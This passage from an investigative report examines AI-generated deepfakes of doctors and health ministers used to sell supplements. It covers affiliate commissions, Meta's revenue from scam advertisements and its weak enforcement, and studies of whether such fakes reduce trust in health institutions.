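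Full Fact also found a blog that explains how to earn money from Wellness Nest with deepfakes, including how to choose whom to impersonate and how to avoid the platforms' detection. This does not prove that the company approved. Affiliates earn money only when somebody buys, and a trusted face helps to sell, so they have a reason to make deepfakes even if nobody at the company asks for them.

When the university's communications team reported the videos, TikTok replied that it had found no violations. Taylor-Robinson and his children reported them too, and a couple of days later TikTok agreed that the videos broke its guidelines, but it only restricted their visibility and stopped recommending them. It permanently banned the account after Full Fact emailed on 24 September, more than six weeks after the colleague's message. By then the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views and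 2,878 bookmarks. TikTok blamed a moderating error. The case had reached Full Fact through the Health Foundation, a charity that funds its health fact-checking. A doctor without such a contact would have had only TikTok's reporting system.

Full Fact found apparent deepfakes linked to Wellness Nest on other platforms. YouTube labelled the videos on one account as altered or synthetic. Meta said it removes harmful misinformation, but Full Fact could see no action against the Facebook and Instagram accounts it had pointed out. X had not replied when the article appeared.

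### Commissions, cheap videos and accounts for sale

The commissions can be large. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes how Harry Chang, a New Zealander, used two AI-generated women and a script adapted from another account to sell a liver supplement from the brand Rosabella. The video drew 1.3 million views, and Chang says it made him $67,420. Rosabella's founder, Luca Washenko, has boasted of paying creators more than $400,000 in a month. Both dollar figures come from videos aimed at would-be creators, so they may be exaggerated.

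In February 2026, Humann sued its competitor Ambrosia Brands, which owns Rosabella. Humann alleges that Ambrosia coached creators in a private chat channel and so influenced hundreds of videos featuring invented doctors. Like Wellness Nest, Ambrosia puts the responsibility on outsiders, arguing that Humann has alleged no facts showing that Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to what others posted.

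In July 2026, The New York Times examined hundreds of social media advertisements for supplements. Many of the avatars had fake credentials and staged offices, according to *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation* (McEvoy, 2026). One person bought a moringa supplement after seeing a Facebook advertisement, and US health agencies later linked the supplement to several salmonella infections. EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* identifies a product in the investigation as Rosabella Moringa and its buyer as an older woman with an autoimmune condition.

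The videos cost very little to make. Marketing Magazine reports that a Chinese agency with 40 employees and hundreds of accounts says it makes about 1,200 AI videos a day at roughly $10 each. The agency also advertises toys and electronics, so this figure is not a count of fake doctors. An untested supplement called Modern Antidote, marketed almost entirely by AI avatars, costs just under $50 a jar, according to The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026). If an affiliate earned 20% on each jar, one sale would roughly cover the cost of a video, so it makes sense to produce dozens of versions and see which one sells.

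Most of the 18 fake-doctor TikTok accounts that Science Feedback found in a few hours for *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) did not openly sell anything. Several had far more than the 10,000 followers needed to join TikTok's Creator Rewards Program, which pays for popular videos longer than a minute, although Science Feedback does not know whether TikTok paid any of them. *当“AI神医”涌入社交平台* (2026), from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), covers 25 Instagram accounts that had Meta's blue verification badge and earned commissions on supplements sold through Amazon. One was a "Siberian village doctor" who offered a scientific way to reverse high blood pressure. A source estimated that such an account could itself sell for €26,000.

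Channel operators can also use an audience gathered with health advice for other purposes. The Taiwan FactCheck Center and Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security analysed 74 YouTube channels with AI-generated doctors in June 2026. Chen reports that 15 of them abruptly switched from health to subjects such as welfare policy, financial crises and war. Some channels had Chinese names but Vietnamese, Polish or Portuguese words in their permanent identifiers, which suggests that someone had created them in bulk for other countries.

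### The sellers

Some of the sellers are large, registered companies. In *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was*, Silverman (2026) traced more than 70 invented doctors and health experts to a network around Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company that sells diet apps and supplements. He and reporters from six partner organisations analysed more than 30,000 Meta advertisements. One advertisement cited a gynaecologist who did not exist and linked to an article in which two more invented doctors recommended a diet app. Companies in the network also used real doctors' names and likenesses without permission.

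Kilo reported revenue of €404.3 million in 2025 and spent more than €200 million, about half of it, on marketing. A former employee said that Facebook advertising for some products cost between €1.5 million and €2.5 million a month. The revenue covers everything the company sells, so the share the fake doctors brought in is unknown, but a business that spends this much on advertising is a valuable customer for a platform.

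Other sellers are almost impossible to identify. Reporters at the Taiwan FactCheck Center examined three shopping sites that sold the same products in the name of Da-Wen Lu, a glaucoma specialist. All three had domains registered for only one year and used privacy services to hide their operators. Two listed locations in the Chinese provinces of Shanxi and Fujian, and the third listed Arizona. Registration details are weak evidence of where a seller is, but patients had brought Lu products whose labels named factories in Guizhou and Guangdong. Lu and another impersonated doctor told Chen that some of the eye drops may be little more than saline, and that pills for lung disease are often starch and flavouring. Such products would cost almost nothing to make, leaving plenty of money for advertising.

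This business dates back to at least 2024, when the security company Bitdefender found more than 1,000 deepfake health videos in three months, according to Techopedia. The advertisements ran on Meta's platforms and featured cloned politicians and doctors, and one page promoting the products had over 350,000 followers, The Record reported.

In February 2026, Meta announced a lawsuit against Brites Corp, a Brazilian operation it accused of using deepfakes of a prominent physician to advertise unapproved health products and of selling courses in the same tactics (Meta, 2026). Drauzio Varella, a well-known oncologist whom Brites impersonated, called the lawsuit "a drop in the ocean", Arab News reported. He also called Meta's platforms "partners in the fraud" because, he said, they earn billions from spreading such videos.

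### What Meta earns from scam advertisements

The best evidence for Varella's accusation comes from internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the news agency's articles from November and December 2025. Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling and banned medical products. Staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, worth about $7 billion a year to the company. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower because many of the advertisements were legitimate, but he declined to give it.

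Reuters gives no separate total for health products or for fake officials. But Meta's staff identified a group of scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk, including those that falsely claimed to represent a public figure. The test case would belong in this group. Meta earned $3.5 billion from these advertisements every six months. According to a November 2024 document, that was almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement over scam advertisements would cost.

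Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram compete in an automated auction. Meta's systems first estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and Meta bans those rated at least 95% likely. Likely scammers below that threshold can continue to advertise but must pay more to win. A seller rated 90% likely to be a fraud could therefore keep showing the public a fake minister at a higher price. Stone said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests it reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. If so, Meta did not profit from the surcharge itself, but it still accepted money from advertisers it suspected of fraud.

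According to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would reduce Meta's total revenue by more than 0.15%, or about $135 million. Stone said this was a projection, not a hard limit. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and other prohibited advertising from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. Meeting these targets would be a substantial improvement, but Meta would still receive billions of dollars from such advertising.

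AI Forensics' *A Pill Hard To Swallow* identified more than 46,000 health scam advertisements that Meta had approved and shown to European users over 292 million times. Most promoted drugs or "cures" that no national or European health body had approved.

### Why complaints fail

A complaint can fail because the platform's rules do not cover an obvious fake. In April 2025, Meta staff found that an account posing as the Canadian prime minister had bought $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam advertisements, and noted that the company's rules at the time would not have caught it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company removed the advertisements for other reasons. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff concluded that only 23% broke its rules and that the others violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". An account posing as a health minister could probably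 get through in the same way.

Many user reports also lead to no action. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The estimate is three years old and covers messages, not advertisements. Stone said in 2025 that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. There may have been fewer scams, but some users may also have stopped reporting them because they had learned not to expect a response.

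Paid advertisements are particularly hard to report. Platforms show them to the audience the advertiser chose, so a minister in a fake endorsement may never see it and has to rely on the public to send it in. Sellers also run many versions at once, so a complaint about one may leave the rest running. The Taiwanese page that impersonated Chang Shan-chwen ran 28. In October 2025, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) stated that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content.

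The European Commission returned to the subject on 3 December 2026 with a preliminary finding that Meta had not protected users from scam advertisements, including ones with AI-generated public figures. "Evidence suggests that Meta failed to learn from previous experiences," it wrote (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026). The Commission wants easier reporting and better checks on advertisers (Abdullahi, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and can respond before any final decision under EU law (Bot Mutiny, *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram*, 2026).

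Even a successful complaint may achieve little. *Clickbait Cures*, a report on health advertising on Meta and Google, found that the companies mostly remove individual advertisements and leave the advertisers in place. Jin-Shing Chen, chief of surgery at National Taiwan University Hospital, believes that more than a dozen campaigns have used his name. He says that as soon as one video comes down, another appears.

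Sellers abroad can also get around enforcement through intermediaries. Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies, which share their accounts with smaller ones. When Meta's systems flag an advertisement from one of the large agencies, it stays online until a person reviews it, which may take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay gives scammers time to reach huge audiences. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned content from about 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had asked staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The team halved the share within months, so the earlier level was technically avoidable.

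### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 Meta sent legal demands to eight marketing consultants who had offered services such as restoring banned accounts or renting out trusted ones. It also said that its protections against fake endorsements covered the images of more than 500,000 celebrities and public figures. One of these protections is face matching, which compares any face in a suspected scam advertisement with public figures' profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024). Public figures in the UK and the EU have to opt in, according to a March 2025 update to the same source.

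Face matching should work reasonably well against re-voiced footage, which shows the official's real face, if the official has a profile and has opted in where necessary. But Selbie does not use social media. Face matching cannot help with invented experts or with notices that carry only an agency's logo, and it starts only after something else has made the advertisement look suspicious.

The largest change concerns advertiser verification. In March, Meta (2026) said that verified advertisers would account for 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses such as ice cream shops. The remaining 10% is about the share of revenue that Meta internally attributed to scams and banned goods in 2024, so the effect of the change depends heavily on whether Meta judges the risk correctly. Meta also said that it removed 159 million scam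 advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. That percentage covers only the advertisements Meta caught, and TikTok's claim to find 99.3% of the content it removes without a user report has the same limitation.

Fakes were still getting through in October, when Summers reported in *Fake AI doctors used to promote one-star antifungal treatment* that one page was running more than 200 advertisements on Meta's platforms for a nail treatment he could not find on Australia's register of approved medical products. Many of the advertisements featured AI-generated medical staff. A poster in one video was headed "ANOTOLMARY FOOT" and showed a foot with four toes. Google's detection tool confirmed that Google's AI had made or edited the videos. The seller's site gave no postal address or telephone number.

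Verification would make it easier to find sellers who hide behind disposable websites, if their documents are genuine. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that advertisers there use AI to forge these documents. In late 2024, Meta concluded that half of the advertising from newly verified Chinese resellers broke its safety rules. A seller with a verified identity can also advertise dishonestly. Kilo has a headquarters and audited accounts, but its network still advertised with doctors who did not exist.

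## Do the fakes damage trust in health institutions?

Malkoç argues that faked clinicians wear down public trust in medical institutions. For that to happen, people have to see the fakes, and some have to believe them or start to doubt genuine material. That belief or doubt then has to change their opinion of the institution, and this affects their health only if they act differently as a result. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence, mostly with fakes of politicians and celebrities. They have good evidence that many people cannot tell a fake from the real thing, but much weaker evidence that a fake lowers trust in the institution it imitates. In a set of large German experiments, a short-term fall in trust did not change what people intended to do.

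### How many people see the fakes

There is no reliable estimate of how many people have seen a faked health official. Videos have view counts, but one person can account for several views, and a view may last only a moment. Surveys ask about much broader categories. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,283 adults in July 2025 and found that 72% had seen social media content about weight loss, diet or nutrition in the previous month, while 38% had seen content about vaccines. Sellers of diet products therefore have a large potential audience, but most of the content people reported seeing may be genuine.

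The US National Cancer Institute's Health Information National Trends Survey asks social media users how much of the health information they see there is false or misleading. Of 5,041 users in 2022, about 36% answered "a lot" and another 46% "some" (Chandrasekaran, Sadiq T and Moustakas, 2024, *Racial and Demographic Disparities in Susceptibility to Health Misinformation on Social Media*). *Perceptions of health misinformation on social media*, an analysis of the 2024 round, gives a combined figure of 81.6% for the two answers, almost exactly the same as in 2022, although deepfake health advertisements were already circulating in large numbers by 2024. The question may be too coarse to register a change, since "some" could mean one bad post a month or ten a day.

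*Taiwan's 2025 misinformation survey* (Sung, 2026) reports that 96.5% of 2,755 respondents had encountered false information of some kind. The respondents came from National Taiwan University's online survey panel in October 2025. Investment scams were the most common type, followed by political falsehoods and attempts to steal personal data. Sung does not list health among the other common topics. The article's passage on "AI doctors" reports what experts said when the survey came out, and its figures do not come from respondents.

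All these surveys record people's impressions. Malkoç cites a 2026 paper in *Nature Aging* by Lyons and colleagues, whose title states that exposure to low-credibility health content online is limited and concentrated among older adults. Both findings can be true, because almost anyone can remember seeing a dubious cure even if such content makes up a small part of what they read. A seller of blood-pressure pills would also choose an older audience, so a fake minister could reach few people overall but many of those most likely to buy.

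### Whether people recognise a fake

Malkoç's figures on voice cloning come from Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 people living in the United States with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using recordings of only two spoken prompts from each person. In one experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They therefore mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes.

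In the other experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be synthetic, which makes the test more like an ordinary phone call. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener heard one person in 83% of the pairs, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for real clips of two people with similar voices. Besides sounding human, a clone therefore persuades most listeners that a particular person is speaking, which is what someone impersonating a chief medical officer needs.

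The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners judged longer ones more accurately, so a long call would give the victim a better chance of spotting a fake. The listeners also did not know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which also tested unfamiliar voices, points out that people know well how their partners and friends sound but make more mistakes with voices they know only slightly. A minister's voice is usually one that people know only slightly.

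Results for video vary more. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which viewers did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their own ability. Barrington and colleagues cite a larger one in which people separated fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time, and they attribute such differences to the kinds of video researchers used. In the Taiwanese survey, more than 70% of respondents were confident they could spot false AI content, but Sung reports no test of whether they could.

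AI-written text also deceives people, which matters for forged notices and posts in an official's name. In an experiment that Baydili and colleagues describe, 697 participants rated false tweets written by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, as true more often than false tweets written by people. Current models write far better than GPT-3.

Most participants in these experiments knew they were supposed to look for fakes. People scrolling through Facebook are not looking for them and will probably notice fewer. Real advertisements do offer clues that a five-second clip lacks, such as an unfamiliar shop or an absurd promise, but cloning tools have improved since the researchers made their recordings, so the published detection rates may already be too optimistic.

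### Whether a deepfake changes beliefs

A viewer can believe a video of a minister is genuine and still think the minister is wrong about the pill. Ching and colleagues searched five databases in April 2024 for evidence that deepfakes change what viewers think, remember or do, and found only 22 relevant studies among about 2,000 papers. Eight found effects on beliefs, two examined false memories and four examined intentions, mainly whether people would share the video.

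Only six of the 22 studies compared deepfakes with another way of presenting the same falsehood. In two of these, participants found the deepfake more vivid and credible than text. In two others it was no more credible than text, and in the remaining two it was no more likely than text to create false memories. An invented quotation from the WHO's director-general might therefore mislead as many readers as a video of the same words would. Researchers have not shown that falsehoods are more persuasive on video, although sellers clearly believe video is worth paying for.

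Two experiments in the review are relevant to the impersonation of officials. In one, a deepfake of a politician lowered participants' opinion of the politician even though they did not find it credible. If the same is true of health ministers, a fake advertisement could damage a minister's reputation even among people who know it is fake. In the other experiment, people were more likely to accept a deepfake as authentic if they trusted the politician it showed. That would make the most trusted officials the most useful to forgers, whose fakes would depend on the trust they are thought to destroy.

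In a third experiment, participants found deepfakes more credible when the page showed more views, and more authentic when the channel had more followers. The hundreds of thousands of views on the fake of David Taylor-Robinson may therefore have made it more credible to later viewers.

None of the 22 studies in the review measured trust in a health institution, questioned participants again later, or observed real behavior such as getting vaccinated. Few of the experiments checked whether the fake was convincing, so a finding of no effect may only mean that the deepfake was poor.

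Without follow-up, studies could miss an effect as well as exaggerate one. A message can become more persuasive with time because people remember the claim and forget why they should discount it, which psychologists call the "sleeper effect". A viewer who learns that the minister's advertisement is fake might, months later, remember only that a minister recommended a natural pill for blood pressure. Ching and colleagues raise this as a possibility that nobody had tested with deepfakes.

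### The experiment with a collapsed bridge

Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *False failures, real distrust*, measured trust in government. In June 2023 they recruited 303 people in the United States and 310 in Singapore through an online panel, matching each country's population by age and gender. They randomly assigned some participants to see an AI-generated picture of a collapsed bridge, presented as a social media post, with a caption placing it in Detroit for the Americans and in the west of Singapore for the Singaporeans. The control group saw nothing. Everyone then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

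In the United States, people who had seen the picture of the bridge averaged 3.48 and the control group 3.19. The gap was about a quarter of the normal spread in people's answers (Cohen's *d* = 0.24) and was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). If one picked a person at random from each group, the one who had seen the picture would be the more distrustful about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the picture had no effect. In Singapore the averages were 2.46 and 2.51, a difference well within chance.

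More educated Americans reacted less to the picture, but this result was also of borderline statistical significance. Scores on a short reasoning test made no difference. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Singaporeans may have been unmoved because they already trust their government more, rarely see infrastructure fail, and live in a country small enough that many would know the bridge was still standing. The researchers do not claim to have shown a difference between the two countries, and participants in each country saw a different picture.

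The largest weakness is that the control group saw no picture, so the experiment cannot show whether the American effect came from the fake or from being reminded that bridges collapse. A genuine photograph of a collapse might have produced the same result. The researchers did not check how realistic their picture seemed, and they measured trust with a single statement straight after showing it, so it is unknown whether the difference lasted.

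The comparison with health is also loose. A picture of a collapsed bridge shows the government failing at its job. The closest health equivalent would be a forged notice that a ministry had let contaminated vaccine or tap water reach the public. The advertisement in which a fake minister recommends a blood-pressure pill instead presents the ministry as competent and helpful. It could still lower trust if a buyer finds that the pill does nothing and blames the minister, or learns of the fraud and blames the ministry for allowing it. A viewer might also think better of a ministry that warns the public quickly. Ahmed and colleagues' experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities, and the studies Ching and colleagues reviewed do not test them.

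### What the odds ratio of 1.66 means

The most precise figure in the debate is an odds ratio of 1.66, but Malkoç misreports its source, the group it applies to and what it means. Malkoç attributes it to a survey of 5,041 US adults and writes that people who often see health misinformation on social media are 1.66 times more likely to distrust health care institutions.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied the 5,041 adults, but their paper did not analyse trust. The figure comes from *Perceived Health Misinformation on Social Media and Public Trust in Health Care* (Stimpson, Park and colleagues, 2025), which covered 3,805 adults who used social media and had made at least one health care visit in the past year. Both papers used the same 2022 government survey, which probably explains the confusion.

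Odds compare the chance that something is the case with the chance that it is not, so an odds ratio of 1.66 does not mean that low trust is 1.66 times as common. Stimpson and colleagues estimated that 11% of people who perceived less misinformation and had experienced no discrimination in medical care had low trust in the health care system. The odds in that group are 11 to 89, or about 0.12. Multiplying by 1.66 gives odds of about 0.21, or a probability of 17%. Low trust would then be about one and a half times as common, an increase of six people in every hundred.

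The gap between an odds ratio and a ratio of percentages grows as the outcome becomes more common. Among people who perceived less misinformation but had experienced discrimination, 33% had low trust. Applying the odds ratio of 1.66 to that group gives about 45%, which is less than 1.4 times as high. These conversions are only illustrations, because 1.66 is an average for the whole sample and Stimpson and colleagues found a particularly strong link among people who reported discrimination. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 1.11 to 2.48. Starting from 11%, that gives a range of about 12% to 23%.

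The survey asked respondents how much of the health information on social media they thought was false, which doesn't measure how much false information they had seen. Someone who believes that vaccines are poison could answer "a lot" because of the vaccine advice that health agencies post, and a nurse who trusts those agencies could give the same answer because of posts about miracle cures. About 35% of the people with high trust in the health care system thought that a substantial amount of what they saw was false. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that Black, Hispanic and very old respondents reported less misinformation, and suggested that Black and Hispanic people may be more susceptible to it. That explanation makes sense only if people can give a low answer because they failed to notice the falsehoods.

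The survey also questioned each person only once, so it cannot show what came first. Misinformation may have reduced people's trust, or people who already distrusted the system may have classed more of what they read as false. A bad experience at a hospital could also have led to both. *Perceptions of Health Misinformation on Social Media*, another paper on the 2022 data, gives a response rate of 28.1%, which is low enough to add some uncertainty. In the 2024 round, trust in the health care system was linked to perceived misinformation only when the researchers compared people who answered "a lot" with everyone else.

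*Variation in Trust in Cancer Information Sources*, a companion paper by Stimpson, Park and colleagues (2024), found that people who perceived a lot of health misinformation were less likely to have high trust in government health agencies for cancer information (odds ratio 0.60, interval 0.47 to 0.77). If half of the other respondents had high trust in the agencies, about 38% of those who perceived a lot of misinformation would have it. There was no such link for doctors or scientists. If deepfakes explained the pattern, one would expect a stronger link for doctors, because sellers impersonate them far more often than they impersonate agencies. Attitudes to government are a more natural explanation, and the survey took place in 2022, before most of the documented deepfakes of health officials.

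### What the polls on trust show

Trust in federal health information has fallen in the United States. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a national poll of 1,036 adults, 16% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal government information about health care, down from 26% in 2024. The margin of error is 4.1 percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop.

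However, trust in federal information fell by a similar amount on every subject that AP-NORC reports. It dropped ten points on jobs and unemployment, ten on abortion, nine on the environment, nine on elections and politics, and eight on inflation. Fake videos of health ministers cannot explain the drop on jobs. Politics is a more obvious cause. Between the two polls the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, who put Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, in charge of the health department. Many people who trusted one administration's information would not trust the other's, even if they had never seen a fake.

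The poll did ask about AI's effect on information in general. About 35% of respondents expected AI to make it harder to correct false information, and 22% expected it to make it easier to know which information about the government is true. These are predictions, and AP-NORC's summary contains no question about whether respondents had seen a deepfake or whether one had changed their minds.

International figures also show a decline in trust. Edelman (2026), a communications firm that advises companies on trust, surveyed about 16,000 people in 16 countries in February and March. It asked whom they trusted to tell the truth about health and about how to protect the public. Global health authorities were trusted by 61%, down four points in a year, and government leaders by 44%, down six.

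Trust fell more for other groups, including friends and family (nine points) and employers' chief executives (eight points), whom sellers rarely need to impersonate. Trust in "my doctor" fell by only two points, to 80%, although sellers impersonate doctors most. The comparison is imperfect because respondents were thinking of a doctor they know, and a person may trust their own doctor while doubting doctors on TikTok. Even so, the figures do not suggest that trust is falling fastest where the fakes are most common.

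The timing of the longer decline also makes it hard to blame deepfakes. *The health misinformation crisis is bigger than anyone thought* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites research from Johns Hopkins University in which US trust in the health care system fell from 71.5% in 2020 to 40.1% in 2024. Most cases in which a deepfake showed a health official date from 2024 or later, while the pandemic and the arguments over it came earlier.

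Edelman also asked people in 13 countries about six health claims, and 70% accepted at least one. Lichtenberg calls the claims widely debunked, but Edelman's milder word, "divisive", fits better. A nutritionist might partly defend one of them, the crude generalisation that animal protein is healthier than plant protein. Others are plainly false, including the claim that vaccines are used for population control, which 25% accepted.

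Among people who accepted three or more of the claims, 54% said that government health officials had influenced their health decisions, compared with 37% of those who accepted none. The first group also reported more influence from friends, influencers and AI platforms, so they seem to take advice from almost everywhere. They may therefore be receptive to a fake minister, and they are less sceptical of officials than a collapse in trust would suggest.

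### Whether trust changes behaviour

Surveys consistently find that people who trust scientists are more willing to follow health advice. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science* (Wingen, Posten and Dohle, 2025) reports the same pattern among 326 people in Germany who had not yet had a Covid-19 vaccine in March 2021. Those with more trust in scientists were much more willing to be vaccinated, with a correlation of 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They were also more willing to wear masks, wash their hands and keep their distance.

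The researchers then tested whether changing people's trust would also change these intentions. Participants read ten real statements that well-known scientists had made about Covid-19, and learned after each one whether it had turned out to be correct. One group saw eight correct statements and the other saw only two. In the second study, with 1,707 participants, the group that saw mostly correct statements rated its trust at 5.0 out of 7 and the other group at 4.3, but their intentions hardly differed. The group with more trust was even slightly less willing to wear masks or be vaccinated, but this did not recur in the next two experiments.

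Across the three experiments, with 3,761 participants in the groups compared, Wingen and colleagues found no significant effect on any of the four intentions. Trust and intentions were still strongly correlated among participants whose trust the researchers had not tried to change. Something else, such as a general outlook or political loyalty, may therefore make people both trust scientists and follow advice.

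These experiments altered trust for a few minutes, whereas a campaign of fakes might do so for years. They concerned scientists, not health agencies, and measured what people said they would do. A mother who has slowly lost faith in her country's vaccination service may well behave differently from someone who has just read that a virologist made a bad forecast. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that vaccinations fall as much as trust does.

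*Variations in Unmet Health Care Needs* analyzed 3,964 social media users in the same 2022 US government survey. Those who perceived substantial health misinformation had higher odds of delaying or not getting necessary care (odds ratio 1.40, interval 1.07 to 1.82). As with the figure of 1.66, nobody knows which came first. Someone who cannot afford a doctor may spend more time looking for answers online and so see more misinformation.

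False messages can also change behaviour without lowering anyone's trust in an institution. Baydili and colleagues describe a randomised study by Loomba and colleagues in which online misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines reduced people's intention to be vaccinated, but they note that this does not show whether deepfakes would have an effect of the same size. The patients who stopped taking their diabetes medication after seeing fake videos of the New Zealand specialist Rinki Murphy did so because they trusted her. The same is presumably true of people who ask their doctors for products that a deepfake recommended. In the test case, the patient most at risk from the fake minister is therefore the one who most trusts the real minister. An agency that measures the damage only by its approval ratings could miss this harm completely.

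Researchers have little evidence of harm beyond individual reports. Baydili and colleagues found a "significant dearth" of evidence connecting AI-generated health misinformation, including medical deepfakes, to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. This gap does not mean that the harm is rare, because patients seldom tell a doctor that they swapped their tablets for something from Facebook, and hospitals have no standard way of recording it.

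### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also cause harm by making it possible to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the advantage this gives dishonest people the "liar's dividend". If a recording showed that the minister in the test case really had taken money to recommend the pill, the minister could call it a deepfake. After a year of news about faked ministers, many voters would find that plausible.

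Several findings support parts of this idea. Ching and colleagues describe a study by Twomey and colleagues of tweets about the war in Ukraine, in which the most common kind of misinformation about deepfakes was people wrongly calling real footage fake. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes. In a 2020 experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick, which both Ching and colleagues and Malkoç cite, a political deepfake was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less.

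Together these results show that people often doubt genuine material, and that seeing a fake can increase their doubt. They do not show that anyone has benefited from this doubt by falsely denying genuine material and being believed. None of the three results involves health officials.

Malkoç uses "liar's dividend" more broadly, to mean that fake content reduces trust in real content. The two effects harm different people. If a dishonest official escapes blame, the public loses a way to hold the official to account. The broader effect can occur without a liar. If residents ignore a genuine warning about contaminated water because they assume it is AI-generated, an honest agency loses its means of protecting them.

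The problem affects how agencies should deny a fake. In Jamaica and Malaysia, newspaper reports relied on the health ministry's own statement that the video was fake. Nothing suggests that either statement was untrue, but a dishonest minister would have issued the same one. For the fakes of Theresa Tam in Canada and Terawan Agus Putranto in Indonesia, fact-checkers found the original recordings, which anyone can compare with the fakes. If an agency includes the source footage in its denial, people don't have to take the official's word for it.

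### Malkoç's four layers

Malkoç's paper has the most developed theory of how these effects might combine, with four "layers" of disruption. The discursive layer consists of false claims in fluent medical language with invented citations, which lead readers to judge the claims by their style. The biometric layer is the theft of a real clinician's face and voice. In the temporal layer, which Malkoç calls the "synthetic chorus effect", one person uses AI to create, within hours, websites, patient testimonials, social media profiles and videos that all appear to confirm the claim independently. The systemic layer is the gradual loss of public trust in medical institutions.

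Malkoç theorizes that each layer lowers people's resistance to the next, so the combined harm is greater than the sum of the parts. A woman with high blood pressure might read a convincing article about a natural remedy, then see the health minister recommend it, then find dozens of satisfied customers, and may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Malkoç draws on research showing that people defend a satisfying explanation once they have reached one, and on work about trust between psychotherapists and patients. Malkoç presents the application to AI as a hypothesis and accepts that the layers overlap and can occur in any order.

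The chorus is the most useful addition because it describes something that experiments with a single video cannot detect, though Malkoç says no study has tested it directly. The forecast for institutions is less convincing. The language and the stolen faces work only on people who trust medical authority, so fakes that destroyed that trust would also destroy their own market. Sellers might then switch to other faces, or trust might settle at a lower but still profitable level. Malkoç does not examine how the process would end.

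The odds ratio of 1.66 is the main figure offered in support of the systemic layer, but it cannot show that misinformation caused the distrust. Malkoç also predicts that repeated exposure to deepfakes will reduce trust in clinicians and institutions and discourage people from seeking care, with the strongest effects where trust is already low. The bridge experiment fits the prediction about low trust, since the picture affected Americans but not the more trusting Singaporeans, though two countries are too few to establish a pattern.

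### A study that could settle the question

Malkoç proposes following people over time to test the prediction about institutions. Repeated surveys would be better than a single one because they can show whether exposure to fakes comes before a fall in trust. They would not be enough on their own, though, because people who are losing faith in the health service may start watching channels that carry fakes, and their trust could fall further by the next survey even if the videos had no effect.

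A stronger study would randomly assign participants to four groups and follow them for six months. One group would see a deepfake of a health minister recommending a blood-pressure pill. A second would read the same false endorsement as text, to show whether the video itself matters. A third would see the deepfake and then learn that it was fake. A control group would see a genuine video of the minister on another subject, which would correct the main fault in the bridge experiment. Each participant would report whether the endorsement seemed genuine and answer several questions about trust in the ministry, then answer the same questions after one month and after six.

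By the standard formula, researchers would need about 270 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the American one in the bridge experiment, and nearly 1,600 for an effect of *d* = 0.1, which could still matter across a whole population. They should also record behaviour, with the participants' permission, by checking whether people kept collecting their blood-pressure prescriptions and attended when the ministry invited them for a free check.

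Researchers running the experiment could not ethically leave patients believing that a worthless pill works, so they would have to recruit people without high blood pressure or correct the claim the same day. A same-day correction would prevent them from measuring the effect of an uncorrected fake over six months. A minister would also have to consent to the impersonation.

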